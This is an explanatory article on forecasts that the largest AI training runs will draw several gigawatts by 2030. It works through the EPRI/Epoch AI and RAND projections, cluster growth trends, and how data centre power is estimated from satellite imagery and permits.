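# Forecasts of multi-gigawatt AI training runs by 2030 and the assumptions behind them

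## What it means for a training run to draw gigawatts

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most computation-heavy models of its day, takes a continuous computation called a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers using a huge body of text, images or other data. A large run lasts about three months and needs electricity throughout for the chips, the servers that hold them, the network that connects them and the machinery that cools them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, needed roughly 20 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) during training. The largest runs of early 2025 needed more than 100 MW, and several forecasts put the largest run of 2030 in the gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts). For comparison, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts Seattle's peak consumption at about 1.7 GW and the capacity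 of the largest American power plant at around 7 GW.

Power demand grows because models have kept improving as developers use more arithmetic operations to train them. The total number of operations in a run is its training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Frontier training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, much faster than chip efficiency has improved. Most public measurements come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps databases of AI models, chips and data centres. Epoch AI also prepared *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American non-profit that researches energy.

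### Which watts a forecast counts

Power is the rate at which a training run uses energy. A run that draws 1 GW for 100 days uses 2.4 terawatt-hours of energy, the same as one that draws 2 GW for 50 days. A run can also draw more power but use less energy in total. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, trained the same image classifier twice on one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, changing only how many images the server processed at a time. With small batches, the server drew a median of 4.7 kilowatts for almost 27 hours and used 123 kilowatt-hours. With large batches, it drew 6.3 kilowatts but finished in a little over five hours and used 30 kilowatt-hours. The forecasts for 2030 concern power because a grid connection or power plant has to be large enough to supply the power a run draws.

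The forecasts also concern peak power, the most that a run's hardware and supporting equipment can draw at once. Actual draw is lower. Latif and colleagues trained a language model with 13 billion parameters on a server that its manufacturer rates at 10.2 kilowatts. With the chips 93% busy, the server drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts and a maximum of 8.4, and a stress test of every component added almost nothing to that maximum. This was one server in one laboratory, so the ratio of actual to rated power may not carry over to a cluster of 100,000 chips. If it did, a run with a peak of 5 GW would average closer to 4 GW. EPRI defines its figures as the data centre's peak demand, and notes that a facility with 100 MW of capacity will probably not use 100 MW around the clock.

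IT power and facility power are often confused. IT power covers only the computing equipment, while facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Engineers call the ratio of facility power to IT power power usage effectiveness (PUE) and usually quote it as an average over a year. Google's was 1.09 in 2025. The ratio is higher at peak because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. At 1.4, a gigawatt of computing equipment needs 1.4 GW of supply, so the facility figure for a building can be 40% higher than the IT figure.

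### From one chip to 150 megawatts

The H100 is the Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) that developers used for many of the largest runs of 2024 and early 2025. Nvidia rates the chip at 700 watts. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, add about 575 watts per chip for the processors, network cards and power supplies in the same server. That makes 1,275 watts, which is also what the server's rating of 10.2 kilowatts comes to when divided among eight chips. Storage, network switches and optical links add roughly another 10%, for about 1,400 watts. The article then rounds up to 150 MW for 100,000 chips, and EPRI works with 1,500 watts per chip, which gives the same total:

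100,000 chips × 1,500 watts = 150 MW

Sources differ on whether the 150 MW includes cooling. Patel and Nishball call it IT power, which excludes cooling, while EPRI uses it for a data centre's total peak capacity. If it is IT power, and peak facility power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, the facility would need 180 to 210 MW. The SemiAnalysis article's energy estimate of 1.59 terawatt-hours a year equals an average of 181 MW, so it seems to include the non-IT power.

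The AI company xAI trained Grok 3, a model released in February 2025, on a cluster of this size, with at least 100,000 H100s, at the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. EPRI's paper gives the cluster's peak capacity as about 150 MW, compared with 22 MW for the cluster that trained GPT-4, which is about a sevenfold rise between models released two years apart.

Both numbers are estimates, and Epoch AI's own database lists lower ones, 19 MW for GPT-4 and 110 MW for Grok 3. Epoch AI calculates such figures with a formula from its *Estimation* guide: chip power rating × number of chips × 1.82 for the rest of the server × a PUE that falls over time and stands at 1.08 for 2025. The formula gives 138 MW for 100,000 H100s and 110 MW for 80,000, so a different chip count would explain most of the gap for Grok 3. Even for this completed run, Epoch AI's two figures differ by more than a quarter,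 and any forecast that starts from one of them carries the difference forward.

The proportions differ for newer chips such as those in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Epoch AI multiplies their power by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the facility, or 2.44 in all, so the chips account for only about 40% of the electricity.

### Runs, clusters, sites and national totals

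A training run is a computation, a cluster is a set of chips networked to work on one job, and a site is a data centre campus. A company or a country has many sites. People often quote the power of one of these as if it were the power of another.

In mid-2024, according to Patel and Nishball, no single data centre building had room for a new cluster of even 150 MW, so "a 100,000-GPU cluster" generally meant several buildings on a campus. A run can also span several campuses. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page describes a hypothetical 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometres. With this approach, called distributed training, a run can draw more power than the largest single site can supply.

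A site's capacity is usually larger than the power that any one training run there draws. Amazon and Anthropic have planned a campus in Indiana with 2.2 GW of capacity. It could hold a single run of that size, but EPRI notes that Amazon may use it for other work, such as training smaller models or inference (running finished models for users). Outsiders often can't tell how a site is used. Epoch AI estimates capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs, but the contracts that determine who computes what inside are often secret. A 2 GW site is therefore only weak evidence that anyone has trained a model there with 2 GW, though it suggests that someone could.

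National and worldwide totals are larger still. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, including cooling. For 2030, it considers more than 50 GW plausible in the United States and more than 100 GW worldwide. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, repeats a higher estimate of up to 327 GW by the research organisation RAND. These totals cover all AI data centres in a country or the world, whatever their chips are used for.

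So forecasts of a 5 GW run and of 50 GW of American capacity can both be true, because the first covers one training run and the second covers all uses. The run would take a tenth of the total. Rival developers' runs, research experiments and inference would share the rest, and they need a lot of power. At the three developers that Ostrovsky cites, the final training run took less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development. The most aggressive forecasts are somewhat harder to reconcile with the totals. A single 100 GW run would need nearly all the power in Epoch AI's worldwide figure, leaving little for people to use the resulting model.

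### The relation between compute and power

Two simple products connect a run's training compute to its power. The compute depends on the hardware and on how long it works:

training compute = number of chips × top speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as typical for large runs, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. The power depends on the hardware alone:

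peak power = number of chips × watts per chip, overheads included

Solve the first equation for the number of chips, put the result into the second, and the chip count disappears:

**peak power = training compute ÷ (training time × achieved operations per second per watt)**

The last term is the hardware efficiency achieved during the run. It accounts for losses from idle chips, and its wattage includes server and network overheads. The wattage has to be rated power, because using measured average draw would make the formula yield average power.

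The H100 cluster supplies numbers to try it on. Together, 100,000 H100s have a theoretical top speed of 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second when each number takes up 8 bits. Patel and Nishball put utilisation at up to 35% in that format, which leaves 6.9 × 10¹⁹, and over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) the cluster performs about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spread over 150 MW, its achieved speed is 4.6 × 10¹¹ operations per second per watt. Now run the relation forwards. A developer who wants 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days from this hardware needs

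6 × 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 4.6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 150 million watts.

Ten times the compute in the same 100 days takes 1.5 GW. Spreading the original compute over 200 days halves the power from 150 MW to 75 MW and leaves the energy unchanged, at about 360 gigawatt-hours. Switching to 16-bit numbers halves the original cluster's top speed but raises utilisation to about 40%, so at the same peak power it performs only 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

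The largest known data centre could support a much larger training run than any known so far. In an undated summary, Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It lists an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest known data centre, with about 1.1 GW of power and computing capacity equal to 700,000 H100s. If that whole campus trained one model for 100 days at 35% utilisation, it would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the Grok 4 figure. Developers no longer publish enough information for outsiders to know whether a run of that size has taken place.

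### Growth, and why small differences in it matter

Forecasters rarely know the compute, duration and efficiency of a run that is years away. They do have estimates of how quickly each has been changing. Write the relation for two successive years, divide one by the other, and it becomes a statement about growth factors, the numbers by which each quantity multiplies in a year:

**power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)**

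In EPRI's example, which uses round historical values, compute grows 4x a year, hardware efficiency 1.4x and the length of runs 1.26x, so power grows by 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or 2.27x a year. That is close to Epoch AI's direct measurement, which finds that the power of frontier runs has grown 2.1x a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9x to 2.2x.

The formula is arithmetically true, but using it to predict is riskier because the three factors on the right can influence one another, as EPRI acknowledges. If runs stop getting longer and compute growth stays at 4x, the formula gives power growth of 2.86x, since developers must use more chips to make up for the lost time. But they might instead accept slower compute growth and leave power growth unchanged. Similarly, a much more efficient chip could reduce power use, or it could lead a developer with a fixed power supply to train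 a larger model. A forecast therefore has to assume which quantity developers will hold steady, because the formula doesn't determine it.

The projection starts from an assumed 100 MW in early 2025 and multiplies it each year by 2.2 or 2.9, the low and high growth factors in the EPRI paper.

| Start of year | Growth of 2.2x a year | Growth of 2.9x a year | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.10 GW | 0.10 GW | 1.0 |
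| 2026 | 0.22 GW | 0.29 GW | 1.3 |
| 2027 | 0.48 GW | 0.84 GW | 1.7 |
| 2028 | 1.1 GW | 2.4 GW | 2.3 |
| 2029 | 2.3 GW | 7.1 GW | 3.0 |
| 2030 | 5.2 GW | 20.5 GW | 4.0 |

After one year the two paths differ by a third, which is about the size of the disagreement over how much power Grok 3 needed. After five years they differ by a factor of four. Changing the starting level changes the result only in proportion. From 150 MW, the EPRI figure for Grok 3, the same growth factors give 7.7 and 31 GW. From 80 MW, where EPRI's fitted trend line stood at the beginning of 2025, they give 4.1 and 16.4 GW, which matches EPRI's published range of 4 to 16 GW. "By 2030" can also mean either the first day of that year or the last, and the extra twelve months more than double every number in the bottom row. Published figures for 2030 range from about 4 GW for the largest training run to 100 GW for the largest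 cluster.

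## Forecasts from the growth of training compute

The 4 GW figure comes from EPRI's August 2025 white paper. Joshua You and David Owen of Epoch AI led the research and forecast that the largest training run will draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. In January 2025, RAND had forecast up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. Both teams assumed that training compute would keep growing as it had and calculated how much power that would take.

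### Three growth rates

The forecasters put ranges for compute, hardware efficiency and training time into the growth relation for power.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6x to 4.9x, best estimate 4.2x | Growth among frontier models since 2018, with its 90% confidence interval |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.33x to 1.52x | Past improvement in AI chips, without and with a switch to 8-bit numbers |
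| Training time | 1.10x to 1.20x | A judgement that growth will slow from its past 1.26x to 1.5x |

Only the compute range is a statistical measurement. For the lower efficiency figure, the forecasters averaged two estimates of past progress, 26% a year for a broad set of chips and 40% for the most widely used ones, to get 33%. For the upper figure, they assumed that developers will switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training within five years and that the switch will double efficiency. A doubling over five years is equivalent to about 15% a year, which compounds with the 33% to give roughly 52%. EPRI describes the two figures as plausible scenarios and warns against reading them as lower and upper bounds.

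The range for training time differs most from the historical trend. Many frontier runs already last about 100 days, and a developer whose run takes much longer risks finishing behind a rival who started later with better chips. The forecasters therefore expect runs to lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year. At 15%, runs would lengthen from 100 days to about 200 by 2030.

They found no clear trend in several other factors, so they hold them constant. These include utilisation, which they put at 30 to 40% for large runs, and the power that servers, networks and cooling draw on top of the chips. There is a limit to how much each could change the forecast. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so it could improve by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and eliminating all of Google's cooling and electrical losses would save only about 9% of its power. But a rise in utilisation from 35 to 50% by 2030 would cut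 the power for a given run by almost a third, and the published range doesn't include such a change.

### Turning the ranges into a forecast

With the middle of each range, the calculation is short:

4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6x a year

The extremes are much further apart. Fast compute growth with slow gains in efficiency and training time gives 4.9 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10), or 3.3x. The opposite combination gives 3.6 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20), or 2.0x. Either extreme would require all three quantities to be at the unfavourable end of their ranges or all three at the favourable end.

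The forecasters allowed for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many random trials instead of one calculation. In each trial, a computer draws one value from each of the three ranges and calculates the resulting growth in power. The median was 2.6x a year. A tenth of the trials fell below 2.2x and a tenth above 2.9x, and EPRI uses those two numbers as the ends of its range.

The draws follow log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that people multiply and divide, because their logarithms simply add and subtract. It also means that the simulation is easy to check by hand. Suppose each range in the table covers the middle 90% of its distribution. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then 0.094 for compute, 0.041 for efficiency and 0.026 for training time. If the three vary independently, their squares add:

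√(0.094² + 0.041² + 0.026²) ≈ 0.106

On a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle. Dividing and multiplying the central 2.57x by e^(1.28 × 0.106), or 1.145, gives the published 2.2x and 2.9x. Compute accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance.

EPRI's forecast is best read as conditional. If compute keeps growing at about its recent rate until 2030, power will probably grow by 2.2x to 2.9x a year. This range is not an unconditional 80% probability, because the compute interval behind it reflects how precisely Epoch AI could measure growth since 2018 and gives little information about whether that growth will last. A slowdown to 3x a year, for example, would be far below the growth rates the simulation is likely to draw. EPRI acknowledges this limitation and calls the extrapolation to 2030 a simplification that leaves this uncertainty aside.

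### The historical baseline

The forecasters also made a simpler projection that extends the growth of power itself and ignores compute, efficiency and training time. It uses data going back to 2012 on the "running top five", the five models with the most training compute at any given date, among those whose developers had disclosed enough about the hardware to estimate its power. A line fitted to the logarithms of those power estimates corresponds to growth of 2.2x a year.

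A line fitted to the top five models passes through the middle of the group, but the forecast is for the largest run. Fitting a line to the record-holders alone would have left very few data points, so the forecasters kept all five models and moved the line up by 0.84 standard deviations of the scatter around it, which corresponds to the 80th percentile of a bell curve. This shift raises the starting level but doesn't change the growth rate.

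An earlier paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), also found that power grew 2.2x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9x to 2.6x. It calculated power by multiplying the number of chips in each cluster by their server power and by the data centre's overhead. The largest run in its data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 35 MW, and the trend from there reached 1 GW in 2028. Extending the trend from the model's announcement in December 2023 gives 81 MW at the start of 2025 and 4.2 GW at the start of 2030. EPRI's baseline gives almost the same figures, so another year of data, including Grok 3, hardly changed the projection. Such projections are still uncertain, as the ends of the 2024 paper's confidence interval lead to 1.7 GW and 12 GW in 2030.

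### Where the forecast starts

EPRI's main text puts the starting level at around 100 MW in early 2025, while its appendix puts the trend line at about 80 MW at the beginning of that year. The two figures are compatible. At 2.2x a year, a line that stands at 80 MW on 1 January reaches 100 MW by the middle of April. The 80 MW start reproduces the published range for 2028 as well as the one for 2030:

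| Start of year | 2.2x a year | 2.6x a year | 2.9x a year | Published range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.08 GW | 0.08 GW | 0.08 GW | |
| 2028 | 0.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 2.0 GW | 1 to 2 GW |
| 2030 | 4.1 GW | 9.5 GW | 16.4 GW | 4 to 16 GW |

The median path ends at 9.5 GW, more than twice the 4 GW that people often quote from the paper.

The line fits GPT-4 better than Grok 3. It passes through about 19 MW in March 2023, close to the estimated 22 MW for GPT-4, but reaches the 150 MW of Grok 3's cluster in October 2025, eight months after that model's release. Starting from 150 MW, median growth would lead to 17.8 GW in 2030, above the top of the published range.

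There is a case for either starting point. A record run can be ahead of the trend, and a forecast that starts from an outlier carries the excess forward to 2030. But the forecast is meant to describe the largest run, which in early 2025 was Grok 3. Developers also rarely announce when a run begins, so the data lag the runs in progress by at least several months. At 2.2x growth a year, a six-month lag amounts to a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the lag, like starting from Grok 3, would favour a starting point above 80 MW. The published percentiles cover only growth rates, so the range does not reflect uncertainty about the starting point or the lag.

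### Objections that the forecasters raise themselves

The simulation treats the three growth rates as independent, although developers who can no longer lengthen their runs might accept slower compute growth. In its main forecast, EPRI assumes that they add chips faster instead, and it gives this as the main reason the forecast exceeds the historical trend. It also calls the assumption debatable at the high end, where runs lengthen by only 10% a year and compute growth doesn't slow.

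The growth relation shows what the other response would cost. If power keeps growing at its historical 2.2x, while efficiency and training time grow at the middle of their ranges, compute grows by

2.2 × 1.42 × 1.15 ≈ 3.6x a year

instead of 4.2x. After five years, the largest run would have less than half the compute of the main forecast. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the extra compute would have bought, and the historical record can't settle it, because developers have been able to lengthen their runs throughout the period.

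Better chips could also speed up compute growth instead of saving power. EPRI gives a reason to expect compute growth to hold steady anyway, because larger runs need more data and more preliminary experiments, which better chips don't immediately provide. But if efficiency and compute do rise together, the simulation draws too many trials in which compute grows quickly and efficiency slowly, and those trials produce the highest power figures. The upper half of the range is therefore less well supported than the lower half, and EPRI considers the higher growth rates harder to achieve.

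The forecasters don't model the supply of electricity in detail. EPRI doubts that 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, even if developers spread them over several sites. Since the median path ends at 9.5 GW, that doubt applies to about half of the simulated outcomes. At the upper end, a 16 GW run would need more than 1% of American generating capacity, which is about 1,300 GW. Epoch AI's own summary of the work describes only the lower end as consistent with the multi-gigawatt data centres that companies have announced.

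Another Epoch AI publication allows a rough check from the compute side. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects clusters that cost more than $100 billion and can support runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP, and says that the models will need gigawatts of power. It is possible to be more specific with the white paper's assumptions. An H100 cluster training with 16-bit numbers achieves about 2.6 × 10¹¹ operations per second per watt. Five years of growth at 1.42x raise that to 1.5 × 10¹², and a 200-day run lasts 1.73 × 10⁷ seconds:

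10²⁹ ÷ (1.73 × 10⁷ × 1.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.9 billion watts

A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would draw about 4 GW, at the bottom of the published range. The median path's 9.5 GW would supply roughly 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The two publications don't contradict each other, since "about 10²⁹" may be only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the compute figure fits the historical baseline better than it fits the faster growth in the main forecast.

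### RAND's forecast of 8 GW

RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, forecasts that training could demand as much as 1 GW at one location by 2028, rising to 8 GW by 2030, "if current training compute scaling trends persist". The Epoch AI forecast depends on the same condition. The RAND figures come from the report's summary, which TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes at length.

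Going from 1 GW to 8 GW in two years requires power to grow by √8, or about 2.8x, a year, which is close to the top of Epoch AI's range of 2.2x to 2.9x. If compute grows at 4.2x a year, efficiency and training time together must then contribute a factor of about 1.5 a year. Efficiency growth of 33% a year with runs that lengthen by 12% would give that factor, as would efficiency growth of 40% with runs that lengthen by 6%. Power growth of 2.8x is therefore consistent with longer runs doing little to reduce the power developers need.

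The 2.8x is sensitive to rounding, though, because both figures behind it are round. If RAND rounded to the nearest gigawatt, 1 GW could mean anything from 0.5 to 1.5 GW, and 8 GW anything from 7.5 to 8.5 GW. The implied growth could then be anywhere from 2.2x to 4.1x, which includes Epoch AI's entire range.

The levels in RAND's forecast are more informative than its growth rate. RAND forecasts 1 GW for 2028 and 8 GW for 2030, below the 1.4 GW and 9.5 GW on Epoch AI's median path. RAND's figures imply growth of 2.8x a year, which would put its path at only 44 MW in 2025, less than a third of EPRI's estimate for Grok 3. The same growth from Grok 3's 150 MW would reach 27 GW in 2030. RAND's 2030 figure is moderate despite this fast growth because its path starts from a low level.

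The two forecasts extend the same trend in training compute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) offers a partly separate comparison, since it extrapolates the power of the largest clusters, reaching about 9 GW in 2030. It says this matches RAND's estimate, which it takes to refer to the cluster that hosts the largest training run. However, Pilz and Heim co-wrote both this paper and the RAND report.

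Epoch AI forecasts the power of a training run wherever its chips are, while RAND describes demand at one location, adding that decentralised training could spread it over several. ITU's account of RAND's forecast includes "in a single location" for the 1 GW in 2028 but not for the 8 GW in 2030. A developer could meet Epoch AI's forecast with eight 1 GW campuses, but would need a single 8 GW campus to meet RAND's if it is read strictly. Grid connections in parts of Virginia take four to seven years, according to findings quoted by TweakTown, so a company that applied there in January 2025 could expect power between 2029 and 2032.

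Amazon's campus in New Carlisle reached 1 GW before RAND's date for a location of that size, but it isn't public whether a single training run has used all of that power.

### RAND's separate projection of 327 GW

The same report is the source of the 327 GW figure that ITU repeats for all AI data centres worldwide. RAND's February 2025 newsletter highlighted the report's estimate that AI data centres could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. Pilz and his colleagues derived these figures from the supply of AI chips, which they assumed would keep growing exponentially.

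EPRI supplies two of the inputs. RAND put worldwide AI capacity at 10.7 GW at the beginning of 2025, and used a growth rate of 70% a year that comes from an Epoch AI estimate of how fast chip production could expand. Suppose that the industry adds 10 GW in 2025 and that each year's addition is 70% larger than the last, with no chips retired:

| End of year | Added during the year | Total | RAND's figure |
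|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 GW | 21 GW | 21 GW |
| 2026 | 17 GW | 38 GW | |
| 2027 | 29 GW | 67 GW | 68 GW |
| 2028 | 49 GW | 116 GW | |
| 2029 | 84 GW | 199 GW | |
| 2030 | 142 GW | 341 GW | 327 GW |

The reconstruction stays within 5% of the published totals, including the 21 GW for 2025 that ITU reports. It also explains why EPRI gets only 140 GW from the same 70% growth rate. EPRI multiplies the whole stock of 10 GW by 1.7 five times, which gives a total for the start of 2030. RAND's totals seem to run to the end of that year, and they grow faster at first because the 10 GW added in 2025 nearly doubles the existing stock.

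The extra year could also matter for the training forecast. If RAND dated its 8 GW run to the end of 2030, it should be compared with Epoch AI's paths twelve months later, when the 2.2x and 2.9x paths reach 9 GW and 48 GW. RAND's figure would then be below the whole range. If RAND meant the start of the year, its figure is near the middle of the range for that date.

Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, about 30 GW, is above RAND's total projection of 21 GW. Epoch AI counted the chips that the major manufacturers had sold, multiplied each type by its rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. Some of those chips may not yet have been installed in a data centre, and a multiplier below 2.5 would narrow the gap. Even so, the first year gives no sign that RAND's starting level was too high. One early year can't show whether chip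 production can grow by 70% every year until 2030.

The 8 GW training run that RAND forecasts would use 2.4% of the 327 GW of total capacity it projects, leaving room for about forty runs of that size. Epoch AI's largest run, at 4 to 16 GW, would use 4 to 16% of the 100 GW it considers plausible worldwide. The two organisations' figures for total capacity differ by a factor of three, but their figures for the largest run can still be similar because neither organisation derived that figure from its total.

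### Revisions in 2026

The revisions that EPRI and RAND published in 2026 concern total demand and the supply of power. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will consume 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5% today. EPRI built its low, medium and high scenarios from state-level data on sites in operation, under construction and announced. *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, February 2026) reports that the estimates are about 60% higher than those of two years earlier. The top of EPRI's 2024 range was 9.1%, roughly the bottom of the new one. But the figures cover everything that runs in a data centre, including streaming and cryptocurrency, and they don't translate into a new number for the largest training run.

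In March, RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) assessed 22 American locations, including 17 Department of Energy sites and three retired power plants, and found moderate potential at most of them. In June, RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimated that reforms to permits, grid connections, transmission and backup generation could free 92 to 297 GW in the United States by 2030. RAND added up the low and high estimates for each kind of reform to get these totals, which it calls uncertain. Even 92 GW is almost six times the top of Epoch AI's range for a single run, but a developer would still have to compete with every other user of electricity to secure its share in the right places and in time to train.

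## Forecasts from the growth of clusters, and the sites built so far

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the growth of the clusters used to train models, rather than from the models themselves. Developers publish less and less about their training runs, but they still announce new clusters, often with the number of chips. In April 2025, a team led by Konstantin Pilz, who also co-wrote RAND's forecast, collected such reports in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The paper estimates that the largest cluster on a single campus will need 9 GW in June 2030. Companies have since opened enough large sites to test the early years of that extrapolation.

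### Five doublings from Colossus

The paper counts a set of AI chips on one campus as an "AI supercomputer" if it can support large-scale training and had at least 1% of the computing speed of the most powerful system at the time, a threshold that rose each year. The team ran Google searches for successive 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used the language model GPT-4o to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked each candidate by hand. These searches and existing lists, such as the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, yielded 501 systems for those years.

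The team estimates that the list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. It includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs, but coverage varies by company, from about half of Meta's capacity to none of Apple's. The growth rates come from just the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

| Quantity | Growth per year (90% interval) | Colossus, March 2025 | Extrapolation to June 2030 |
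|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 2.5x (2.4x to 2.7x) | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 2 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Number of chips | 1.6x (1.5x to 1.8x) | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x (1.8x to 2.1x) | $7 billion | $200 billion |
| Power | 2.0x (1.6x to 2.2x) | 300 MW | 9 GW |

The power forecast amounts to about five doublings:

300 MW × 2⁵ = 9.6 GW

Applying the ends of the 90% interval to the same five years gives a range of 3.1 to 15.5 GW, close to the 4 to 16 GW that EPRI published for the largest training run.

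The forecast depends heavily on the choice of Colossus as the starting level. Colossus needed 300 MW in March 2025, while the fastest system of June 2024 had needed only 40 MW. Over a longer period, the record grew more slowly than the fitted trend, from 13 MW in January 2019 to 300 MW in March 2025, or about 1.7x a year. This is partly because the leaders of 2019 were government machines that were large for their time. At 1.7x a year, 300 MW would become about 4 GW in five years. Company-owned systems gained speed faster than the rest, however, and the team notes that extrapolating from those alone would give higher figures for 2030.

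Pilz and his colleagues thought developers could get the chips and the money. Two million chips would be 1 to 27% of world production in 2030, depending on how fast production grows. The buildings would add about $90 billion to the $200 billion of hardware. A later rule of thumb from Epoch AI, about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, gives a similar total of $270 billion. Pilz and his colleagues were more worried about power, since 9 GW is the output of nine nuclear reactors and no existing industrial facility uses that much. They thought 2 GW in 2028 was likely feasible, and expected developers to spread later runs over several campuses.

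### What companies had built by November 2026

On the paper's schedule, the largest cluster would need 600 MW in June 2026 and 1 GW in June 2027. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle campus reached a computing capacity equivalent to about 690,000 Nvidia H100 chips in late March 2026, and its power at roughly that capacity is 1.1 GW, so a site passed 1 GW more than a year ahead of the paper's schedule.

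Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranked New Carlisle first with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, the second Memphis site of SpaceXAI (which now includes xAI), followed with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. Later that month Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved it into first place.

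| Site | IT power, late November 2026 | H100-equivalents | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | OpenAI |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | Meta |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Pilz and his colleagues included cooling in their power figures, so those figures should be compared with facility power. At the ratio of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for most companies, Colossus 2 could draw about 1.7 GW. Annual doubling from the paper's 600 MW in June 2026 gives only 0.8 GW at the end of November.

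The highest IT power at any one site has also been growing faster than the paper's trend. In September 2026, Axel Campos and Ben Cottier found that it had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. That is 2.3x a year, compared with 2.0x in the 2019 to 2025 data.

In a June analysis, Cottier found that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year. Dividing that by the 2.3x annual growth in power gives growth of about 1.4x a year in computing per watt, close to the efficiency growth that EPRI assumed.

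Two years of records is a short series, and the June analysis had only ten observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied their dates and sizes within plausible errors, the growth rate for computing capacity ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x. But the fitted line has held up since. Extended to the end of November, it reaches about 1.46 million H100-equivalents, within 2% of the current estimate for Colossus 2.

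### Power estimates from satellite images and permits

Owners seldom disclose these capacities, so Epoch AI infers most of them from what it can see outside the buildings. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 current Nvidia chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 kilowatts for a rack in other data centres. The equipment that removes so much heat usually has to be on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

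Analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those measurements into the heat that each unit can remove. Epoch AI then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 MW.

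Permits also help in estimating a site's power. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application gives their number and size. Generators often cover a site's full peak load, but at the largest AI sites they increasingly cover only part of it. If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI calculates the power from that number instead. It considers this method more reliable than the cooling model, but chip counts are harder to get.

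For Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Opening dates are estimates too. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't yet in place.

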